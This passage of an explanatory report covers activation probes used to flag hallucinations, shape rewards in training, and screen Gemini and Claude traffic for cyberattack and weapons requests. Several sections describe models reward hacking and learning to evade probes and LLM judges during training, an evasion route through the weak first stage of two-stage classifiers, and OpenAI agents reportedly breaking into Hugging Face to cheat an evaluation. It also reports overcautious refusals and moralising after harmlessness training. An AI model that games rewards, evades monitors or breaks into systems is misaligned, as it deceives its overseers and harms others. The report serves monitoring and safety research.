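| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| | 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| | 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
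| | 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| | 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes were clearly better on long answers, including medical ones, which weren't in their training data. This is probably because a token in a long answer can be unlikely for reasons unrelated to facts, such as the model having several good ways to continue the sentence.

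A probe with an AUC of 0.867 still makes many errors. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the linear probe on the 70B model caught 65% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers. If an answer contained 15 invented details and 45 true ones, the probe would correctly warn the user about roughly ten of the invented details, miss the other five, and wrongly flag four or five of the true ones.

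Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score went above a threshold and having it reply that it didn't know. On a hard set of factual questions, the 70B model normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the probes weren't yet reliable enough for production.

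They found that a LoRA probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC when it was applied to text written by another. This would help a company that rents a closed model and has to replay its text through an open one. Baseten, which hosts AI models for other businesses, has tested the same idea with a linear probe and reported F1 scores above 0.95 on news and above 0.70 on logical contradictions.

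### Seven models on short answers

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested linear probes on seven models with 500 trivia questions, and compared the probes with a confidence score based on the token probabilities of the finished answer. They also steered each model along the direction that separated its right answers from its wrong ones, to see whether this would correct any errors.

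| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
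| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Confidence was better in every model except the two smallest. The largest gap was 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B. (The paper's abstract puts that gap at 0.157, which doesn't match the AUCs it reports.)

The failure of steering fits the finding by Guan and Wu and their colleagues that some detectors make poor controls. Roy and colleagues tried six steering strengths on each model and didn't get a single correction. But they steered at only one layer and one token position, and they acknowledge that a more elaborate method might work. The test was also hard to pass. If a model never learned who won a particular race, changing its activations is unlikely to supply the name. At most, steering could reasonably make the model admit that it doesn't know, which the test counted as a failure.

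Roy and colleagues see one remaining advantage for probes in that they can give a warning before the model has written anything. In three of the models, the probe worked best on the activation just after the question, though the difference was statistically significant in only two. A system could use such a warning to look something up before answering. But the early signal was weak. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC was 0.630, compared with 0.752 for confidence in the finished answer. The advantage may also be smaller than it seems, because the model computes the probabilities of its first token before writing it, and an operator could use those just as early. Roy and colleagues didn't test this.

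### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. On trivia questions with Llama 8B, Obeso and colleagues also found that entropy (0.938) beat the linear probe (0.918). This test is the closest of theirs to the experiments of Roy and colleagues, who used short answers and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The linear probe easily beat entropy on trivia only with the 70B model, which is ten times the size of the largest model Roy and colleagues tested.

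Obeso and colleagues also had more training data, about 25,000 labelled answers, while Roy and colleagues had 500 questions per model and had to set some aside for testing. Obeso and colleagues read the activations at the invented name or date, while Roy and colleagues used only the first few positions of each answer. Six of the seven models Roy and colleagues used were older ones trained to predict text but not to answer questions.

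For a short answer from a small model, a company should try the token probabilities first, since they take almost no extra computation. A probe is more useful for long answers, but it needs to be trained on long answers. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

### Using probes to train a model

Goodfire used a larger set of these long-answer prompts for training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) fitted four probes to Google's Gemma 3 12B and used the probes' scores in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and the training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely.

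The reward is the difficult part. A program can check the answer to a maths problem almost for free, but checking a claim about a historical figure takes a person or a language model with web search. Prasad and colleagues paid for that checking once, by having Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label a large set of examples. They fitted the probes to these labels and used the probes in place of Gemini during training:

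1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe picks out each claim that someone could check. Another estimates the probability that Gemma invented the claim, and the system flags it if the probability is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate conversation, the system tells Gemma that a grader has flagged this claim in a student's answer. Gemma can maintain, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts.
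4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each attempt. A probe on the copy's activations estimates whether the correction worked, and a separate probe does the same for retractions.
5. Training makes the attempts with high scores more likely.

Retracting a claim is much easier than correcting it. Before training, about 69% of Gemma's retractions were good, compared with 15% of its corrections. A model could therefore earn a steady reward by retracting everything, so Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to get about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. The frozen copy also acted as an ordinary LLM judge and withheld the reward from attempts that were unreadable or too vague.

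The probes read raw activations, without an SAE. Building them didn't require knowing how Gemma produces fabricated claims, so they are proxies that take little work to build, like Rakuten's filter.

### How much of the improvement came from training

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this depended on running the probes while the model was answering. Out of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers:

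| What happened | Hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model invented less, even without the probes | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer prevented later hallucinations | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

A company that trained the model this way and then switched off the probes would keep only the 10% reduction. To get the full 58%, it would have to run the probes on every answer, insert the corrections into the text, and choose each correction from 32 attempts.

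The largest part of the improvement also needs surprisingly little training. After retracting one claim, a model seems to become more careful about the next. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work for general readers, reports that this effect gave the untrained model a 24.9% reduction when the system inserted its corrections. With all the effects combined, the reduction for the untrained model with the probes running was roughly 31%. Training and the choice of the best attempt probably account for most of the rest.

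The trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, as before, so it didn't improve just by saying less. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed. In the full system, however, the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and Gemma dealt badly with 42% of those. Gemini graded the final results using much the same procedure that had produced the training labels. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the grades by hand, but any consistent mistake by Gemini could have affected both the training and the test.

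### The 90-fold saving

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps of training. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. That is about 3.5 cents for each of the 9.8 million attempted corrections and retractions, with 32,768 in each step.

The cost comparison excludes labelling. Goodfire trained the two probes that scored corrections and retractions on about 660,000 examples graded by Gemini. At 3.5 cents each, the grades would cost about $23,000, cutting the saving on a first training run from 90-fold to about 13-fold. The cost of labelling the original claims would reduce it further. But Goodfire could reuse the probes in later runs on the same model, so the overall saving would grow with each run.

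A lab might also avoid paying $344,064 by using a cheaper judge. Prasad and colleagues tried the cheapest one available, prompting Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 attempts, the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's grades. As with the Llama model behind Rakuten's filter, the activations contained information that was missing from the model's answers.

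### Whether a model learns to fool the probe

Training on a probe's score rewards the model for evading the probe. The model could write text that the probe happens to misclassify, or it could change its activations so that the probe no longer detects hallucinations. Many researchers find the second possibility more worrying, because the developer would lose a way of monitoring the model and might not notice.

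We can see both possibilities in the mathematics. Suppose s is the probe's score for a text, the model produces that text with probability P, and training tries to reduce the average score. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model's weights, is

∇E[s] = E[s ∇ln P] + E[∇s]

The term E[s ∇ln P] changes which texts the model writes. The term E[∇s] changes the score of a text already written, by altering the activations behind it. If a frozen copy does the scoring, s depends only on the words, so E[∇s] is zero and the model can't improve its score by changing its own activations. A developer who scores the live model can also omit E[∇s], but the model's activations will still change during training.

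This is why Goodfire used a frozen copy, and it seems to have worked. After training, the probes identified good corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. Apparently, learning to write better corrections was easier than learning to fool the probes. But this check covered only one training run, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might produce a different result.

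Even with a frozen copy, a model can still exploit the probe's mistakes through what it writes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied this problem in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. In one task, the model wrote biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. It learned to add many false claims because the reward for detail outweighed the penalty for being wrong.

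Penalising the model with a probe didn't reduce this. An improved version reduced it by 9%, while the best LLM judge reduced it by 86.2% and suppressed it completely. The probe had caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat.

Three differences may explain why Goodfire did better. Wong and colleagues put their probes on the live model because they considered this more realistic for a large training run. They trained the probes on data from other sources, while Goodfire had hundreds of thousands of labelled examples from the same model and task. Wong and colleagues' reward also encouraged the model to invent facts, whereas the only incentive to hallucinate in Goodfire's setup was that the probes might miss it. This makes Wong and colleagues' experiment a harsher test, but developers do sometimes accidentally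 write rewards that encourage the wrong thing.

In a coding task, Wong and colleagues found that the model first learned to evade the probe by cheating in ways the probe had never been good at detecting. Its activations then shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text, even though training didn't use the E[∇s] term. LLM judges had problems too, because the model began adding explanations after its code that made the cheating look innocent. The share of cheating answers with these explanations rose from 5% to 29%.

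A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors whose mistakes were random, and even one that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a probe's mistakes only if the probe makes them consistently. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) give an extreme case in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project. A linear probe identified a small model's correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

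### Penalising cheating through the activations

In November 2026, Goodfire published a broader version of the method. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used it against several unwanted behaviours, including reward hacking. (Detectors that catch reward hacking after training are a separate product.)

Researchers gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They gave it only a range containing the target and instructed it not to open a file that held the exact answer. The model could still succeed honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Within ten updates of ordinary training, it went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time.

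Fel and colleagues then gave each attempt a score from a direction in the activations associated with cheating. They compared it with other attempts at the same puzzle and subtracted up to 0.4 times the result from the reward:

new reward = reward − 0.4 × (score − average) / standard deviation

Solving the puzzle on the first try earns a reward of 1. If the model cheats and its score is two standard deviations above average, its total reward is 0.2. If it solves the puzzle honestly and its score is half a standard deviation below average, its total reward is 1.2, so the honest solution now gets the higher reward.

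Cheating nearly disappeared, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. Simply discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. The improvement also carried over to chess puzzles that weren't part of the training:

| Model | Opened the forbidden file | Solved the chess puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
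| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on number puzzles | 99% | 1% |
| Training with the internal penalty | At most 0.4% | 48% to 71% |

The best honest result on chess came from scoring with a frozen model.

The same paper includes a different penalty, for cases where a concept may be present in the activations but shouldn't influence the answer. A model that screens job applicants, for example, might represent an applicant's gender without using it. Fel and colleagues tested the penalty on sycophancy, measured by how often a model abandons its answer when a user says it's wrong. Hardly any of the training examples looked sycophantic on their own, and removing suspicious ones barely helped. Penalising the influence of a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its original level, while the model still gained the abilities the training was meant to teach. This worked in models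 with up to 32 billion parameters.

### What happens to the probe afterwards

Fel and colleagues also checked whether the original probe could still detect cheating. When they used the full gradient, including E[∇s], its accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they left that term out or used a frozen model, its accuracy was still 87% to 90%. A new linear probe, fitted to fresh activations, reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the activations still contained the information even when the original probe could no longer detect it.

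A developer could therefore fit a new probe from time to time, but this only helps if reliable labels are still available and someone knows that the old probe has stopped working. Training the model further with each new probe can also make things worse. In a very small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction that a linear probe could read. When they did this at least every ten steps, the unwanted information became almost invisible to linear probes, but the network kept using it in a nonlinear form that a more complex probe could recover almost perfectly.

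A frozen copy protected the probe better but didn't guarantee good behaviour. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained two models to give less harmful answers, with a score from a frozen copy as the only reward. Harmful answers nearly disappeared and the original probe kept working. But the models also refused 14% to 20% of a set of safe requests, and with longer training they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were useless to the user.

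I think this evidence supports training on a frozen probe for a limited time if someone checks the results by another method, but it doesn't support trusting the same probe both to train a model and to certify it. On The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026, Balsam and McGrath acknowledged that their training methods were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. The November tests didn't settle the matter, since Booth reported in TIME (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*) that they used models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who had commented on a draft of the paper, told TIME that the method "could be a breakthrough", though its use would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns.

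*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids the penalty. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, the method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of weights, then removes those weights after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. The method still needs a monitor, but it doesn't reward the model for evading it.

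### Products and payment

As of late 2026, no commercial chatbot seems to publicly offer warnings from a hallucination probe, and no company seems to list a price for them. Goodfire's public online viewer for examples from its Gemma experiment is a research demonstration, and Baseten's work on detecting hallucinations was also research. When Goodfire announced its $150 million funding round in February 2026, it listed monitors that run while a model is in use among its platform's purposes, but didn't mention hallucination warnings. A company could be using such probes without disclosing it.

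The error rates are probably one reason for the lack of products. Even in Goodfire's full system, about 15% of the flagged claims were not hallucinations, and the probes missed 44% of the hallucinations. A user who saw no warning beside a legal citation might wrongly conclude that somebody had checked it. Web search is also a strong competitor because it can show the user a source, which a probe can't. A probe could still save money by selecting which claims to search for. Prasad and colleagues suggest something similar for training, with an expensive checker taking over from the probe whenever its result is uncertain.

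## Probes that screen for misuse at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google and Anthropic have built systems that screen for misuse by using a probe, which needs little compute, to decide which cases get a check that needs much more. For hallucinations, this approach is still mostly an idea. The misuse systems are meant to detect users who want help with things like breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons. Training a model to refuse such requests doesn't stop everyone, so the companies also monitor what people ask. A second language model can do this well but uses a lot of compute, and in January 2026 both companies described how probes could reduce the amount needed.

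### Google's task

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to classify because an engineer testing her own company's defences may ask almost the same question as a criminal. Ordinary coding requests can look similar too.

Google's researchers trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. Cybersecurity specialists chose and labelled the attack prompts. The probes use activations from one layer, halfway through the model, and cover only the user's input, so they can't take Gemini's answer into account.

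Every test set differed from the training data. The largest difference was in length, since Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code.

### Why averaging fails on long texts

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the activation at token j. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the system flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a 200-token prompt, the average is (200 − 150)/200 = 0.25, so the system flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt containing the same request, the average is almost exactly −1, so the system lets it through.

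An attention probe learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but even a large weight may not be enough. If each of the 50 harmful tokens counts 3,000 times as much as an ordinary one, their total weight is 150,000, compared with about 900,000 for the rest of the text, so the weighted average is still about −0.29.

A maximum doesn't have this problem, because adding harmless text can't lower it. The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues has several heads, each of which scores the tokens in its own way. The probe takes the highest score from each head and adds them up:

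score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The vector vₕ is the direction for head h, and yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it.

When a probe uses the maximum token score, a single unusually high score can trigger a false alarm. If a harmless token has a one in ten million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens will cause a false alarm about 0.01% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost 9% of the time.

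The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and then uses the highest of these averages:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, for the ten tokens ending at t

score = maxₜ v̄ₜ

The weights αⱼ come from attention, and vⱼ is the score of token j. With equal weights, one outlier token scoring 4 and nine scoring −1 average −0.5, too low to raise an alarm. Ten tokens from the middle of a harmful request average 4, however long the prompt is.

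### Long and unfamiliar prompts

The results follow the arithmetic closely:

| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
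| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare. (The published totals don't match what these weights give when applied to all nine test sets, so the separate columns are more informative.)

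Training on long prompts also solves the length problem, but it was 22 times as expensive as training on short ones. The rolling-window probe performed nearly as well after training only on short prompts, which is useful to a company that expects to retrain its probes often.

Other unfamiliar inputs remained difficult. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several messages. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to be harder to recognise, about twice as many as Flash did. But it missed only 2.4% of a collection of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. It also wrongly flagged fewer short, legitimate security questions than Flash did (6.7% compared with 14.1%).

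The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so combining them makes sense. The combined system relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and uses Flash for the cases in between.

| Screening method | Overall error | Cost compared with Flash on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 2.64% | Less than 1/10,000 |
| Flash alone | 2.04% | 1 |
| Probe, with Flash for uncertain cases | Below 2.04% | About 1/50 |

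The cost saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and they found the best combination by trying different thresholds on the test data. The safer conclusion is that the combined system is about as accurate as Flash and far cheaper to run.

They also acknowledge that they tested mainly one kind of misuse and didn't try to detect a harmful answer while Gemini was writing it. Their methods did little to stop attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

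### The arithmetic of two-stage screening

An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives a simple formula for the cost of such a system:

total cost = p + f × L

Here p is the cost of running the probe on all traffic, L is the cost of running the language model on all traffic, and f is the share of traffic that the probe passes on. Suppose the language model would cost $1,000,000 a month and the probe costs one ten-thousandth of that, or $100:

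| Share passed to the language model | Monthly bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,100 | 99-fold |
| 5% | $50,100 | 20-fold |
| 10% | $100,100 | 10-fold |
| 20% | $200,100 | 5-fold |
| 50% | $500,100 | 2-fold |
| 100% | $1,000,100 | None |

If the probe passes on 5% of the traffic, the bill is $100 for the probe plus $50,000, which is 5% of the full million. Doubling the probe's price would add only $100, while passing on 6% of the traffic instead of 5% would add $10,000. A company should therefore be willing to pay for a more elaborate probe if it raises fewer false alarms. Google and Anthropic both used something more elaborate than a plain average at one layer.

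The share f has to measure the language model's computation rather than count prompts, because a long conversation takes more computation than a short one. Kramár and colleagues state in their main results that the probe passes 8% of prompts to Flash, but they give a figure of about 3% in an appendix. A cost of one fiftieth fits the 3% figure better, unless the prompts that went to Flash were much shorter than average.

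The formula also applies when the first stage isn't a probe. Anthropic tried a small language model that cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total cost is then 0.33L + 0.10L = 0.43L, a saving of a little more than half. The small model accounts for 77% of the remaining cost because it has to process all the traffic.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

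Anthropic's classifiers look for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are called constitutional because Anthropic trains them on conversations that a model generates from a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one language model to check the user's prompt and another to check Claude's answer. It increased the cost of running Claude by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

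Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in steps:

| System | Compute (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

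Checking the prompt and answer together helps because an answer may look harmless without the prompt. It also takes more compute, because a larger model then has to process the answer.

In the final system, a linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a classifier that Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores:

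final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of tests on real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second check. Most of these conversations continued as normal, since the system refused only 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to referring a case to a manager. The second check matters because the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language-model classifiers did.

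### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

Anthropic's training labels cover whole conversations, but the probe has to score a conversation before it ends. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly. If one of them shares its opening with a harmless conversation, ordinary training pushes the probe to give that harmless opening a 50% chance of being harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting each token's training loss in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens. A token with an average score of 3 therefore counts e⁶ ≈ 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe can score the opening as harmless and add almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation adds a lot. The averaging serves much the same purpose as Google's rolling windows.

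Probes worked best with activations from every layer. On about 7,000 conversations from people who had tried to get past Claude's defences, the best probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. Their mistakes also differed more than those of two language-model classifiers, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

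Anthropic puts the new system's extra compute at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. This fits the table above, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The probe accounts for only part of the saving. The version with two language models and no probe needed 27.8% as much compute as the first design, which would bring the overhead down to about 6.6%. Adding the probe reduced it further, to about 0.8%.

The cost formula gives a result similar to the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. With a small language model as the first stage, the system costs 0.43L. Replacing that model with a probe that adds almost no cost and passes on 5.5% of traffic lowers the total to about 0.055L, which is almost eight times less.

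The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the old figure represents only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the old design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third. The final system would refuse about 500 in a million queries, compared with 360 for the version without a probe. Some of those refusals may have been correct.

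The new system did well when Anthropic paid people to attack it. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight test questions. One weakness is too few for a precise estimate of the rate. At the first design's rate of 0.0187 per thousand attempts, we would expect about 3.7 weaknesses in that many attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a system no better than the first design would still have about a 12% chance of showing one or none.

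The earlier Anthropic study also warned that in any two-stage system, an attacker who gets past the weak first stage never faces the stronger model, so the first stage may determine how secure the whole system is. The study's tests didn't cover attackers who targeted the probes directly. The later tests of the complete system addressed this problem, but no such test can rule out a method that nobody has found yet.

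### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring for misbehaviour by its own models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal coding agents skip this layer, and their activity goes straight to a language-model reviewer. OpenAI therefore gives up the saving that a probe would provide on this sensitive work.

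Where OpenAI uses the probes, it sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company is still testing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour.

This sample is a useful safeguard, but it limits the saving. If the probes flagged 5% of activity, the reviewer would have to check that 5% plus a twentieth of the other 95%, or 9.75% in all, so the saving would fall from about 20-fold to about 10-fold. The saving couldn't exceed 20-fold even if the probes flagged nothing, because the reviewer would still check a twentieth of the activity.

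False alarms also take up people's time. Diario TI reports that because of them, OpenAI alerts staff around the clock only about its most advanced training runs.

### Saved costs and protected revenue

Google and Anthropic earn no revenue directly from these probes. Their customers pay to use Gemini or Claude, and cheaper monitoring lets the companies keep more of that money. Probes sold to outside customers, such as the monitors for AI agents available through Baseten, are a separate business.

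Anthropic's figures show that the saving from a probe depends on the alternative. For a lab that spends $100 million a year running its models and has the same overheads as Anthropic, the first version of the classifiers would cost $23.7 million a year, the version with two language models about $6.6 million, and the version with a probe about $0.8 million. The probe would therefore save the lab about $22.9 million a year compared with the first version, but only about $5.8 million if the lab already knew how to build the two-model version.

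The indirect value could be larger. Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the company has said it couldn't rule out needing them. A monitor cheap enough to run on all traffic may help a model get approved for release. That would protect all the model's revenue, but the other safeguards would share the credit, and a more expensive monitor might also have been enough.

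Fewer wrongful refusals could also protect revenue, since a chemist who keeps getting refused may switch to a competitor. Cunningham and colleagues say that the first classifiers were harder to deploy because of their cost and refusals. But the probe seems to have mainly reduced the cost, because in Anthropic's own figures the version with two language models refused slightly fewer queries than the one with the probe.

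The probes are classifiers trained on labelled examples, so neither company needed to know how its model represents a cyberattack or a weapon. Anthropic's probe was trained partly on labels from another classifier. The probes read the activations directly, without the sparse autoencoder that Rakuten's filter uses. Anthropic describes its probe's signal as something like Claude's gut intuition and argues that it is harder to fool than the model's final answer. The probe makes a different pattern of mistakes, which shows that it adds information but doesn't identify what that information is.

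Kramár and colleagues at Google improved their probe's performance on long prompts by changing how it combines token scores, without finding out why any token scored highly. For other unfamiliar inputs, they recommend training on more varied examples, so labs will need a steady supply of newly labeled examples to keep their probes working.

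## Monitors for AI agents sold through Baseten

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run probes inside their own models. Businesses that use open-weight models usually lack this protection, because the developer publishes the weights and other people run them. On 8 October 2026, Goodfire launched monitors for these businesses through the hosting company Baseten. The partnership also includes Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The monitors use probes to watch AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software.

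### Why a host would want to sell them

Baseten gets computing capacity from 20 cloud providers and sells software for running and training open models on it, according to Mint's *The $13 Billion AI Startup Betting on Cheaper Alternatives to OpenAI, Anthropic*. Its customers include Cursor, Mercor and OpenEvidence. Such companies use open models mainly because they are cheap. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run production work on Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60% to 90% less than the American alternatives.

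Many other organisations hold back because they don't trust these models, according to *Our research agenda* by Base Labs, Baseten's research group. Base Labs plans to build safety tools for open models that would address problems such as hidden trigger words and censorship. If a monitor persuaded a cautious bank to rent a Chinese model from Baseten, the company could easily earn more from hosting the model than from selling the monitor.

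The distrust has some basis. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Forkast quotes their finding that K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting cyber exploitation. K3 performed poorly, completing none of the 41 tasks in one set, while top American models completed 20. Better safeguards might not last long. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that removing them takes little skill or money, and that thousands of versions of open models without safeguards are already available.

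A monitor on Baseten's servers lets a business watch its own agents, but it has no effect on someone who runs a stripped model at home. The business can't easily install a probe itself because the activations exist only on the host's servers. The largest models are also harder to work with than those in most interpretability experiments. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* cites their size, more complex designs, long chains of reasoning and use of tools. Goodfire therefore needs a host to reach the activations, and a host without interpretability researchers needs someone to build the probes.

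Customers also have to decide what should happen after an alarm. Recording a false alarm for later review does almost no harm. Pausing the agent delays its work, and blocking it may ruin a long job. Watcher, a rival product from Apollo Research, checks a coding agent's next action before it runs and can either ask a person to confirm the action or block it automatically, according to Inc. Russia.

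Privacy rules complicate this choice. In November 2026, Baseten began offering its models through Microsoft's Foundry platform and promised not to store any prompts or responses there. A live probe can work under this rule because it can discard activations after reading them. But nobody could later review the text that triggered an alarm unless the customer had kept its own records.

### The research behind the monitors

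Goodfire published the research, which was mainly about reward hacking, three weeks before the launch. Reward hacking was in the news because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the same tendency is common in open models. On three widely used benchmarks for agents, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max reward hacked in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

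Those rates depend heavily on what counts as cheating. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution word for word after being told to solve the problem independently, which is clearly cheating. They also include recognising that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, though a careful programmer might legitimately think about hidden tests too. Because the tasks came from well-known benchmarks, the models may have seen some of the solutions during training. Agents working on a company's private code have fewer chances to cheat from memory, so they may well cheat less often than these figures suggest.

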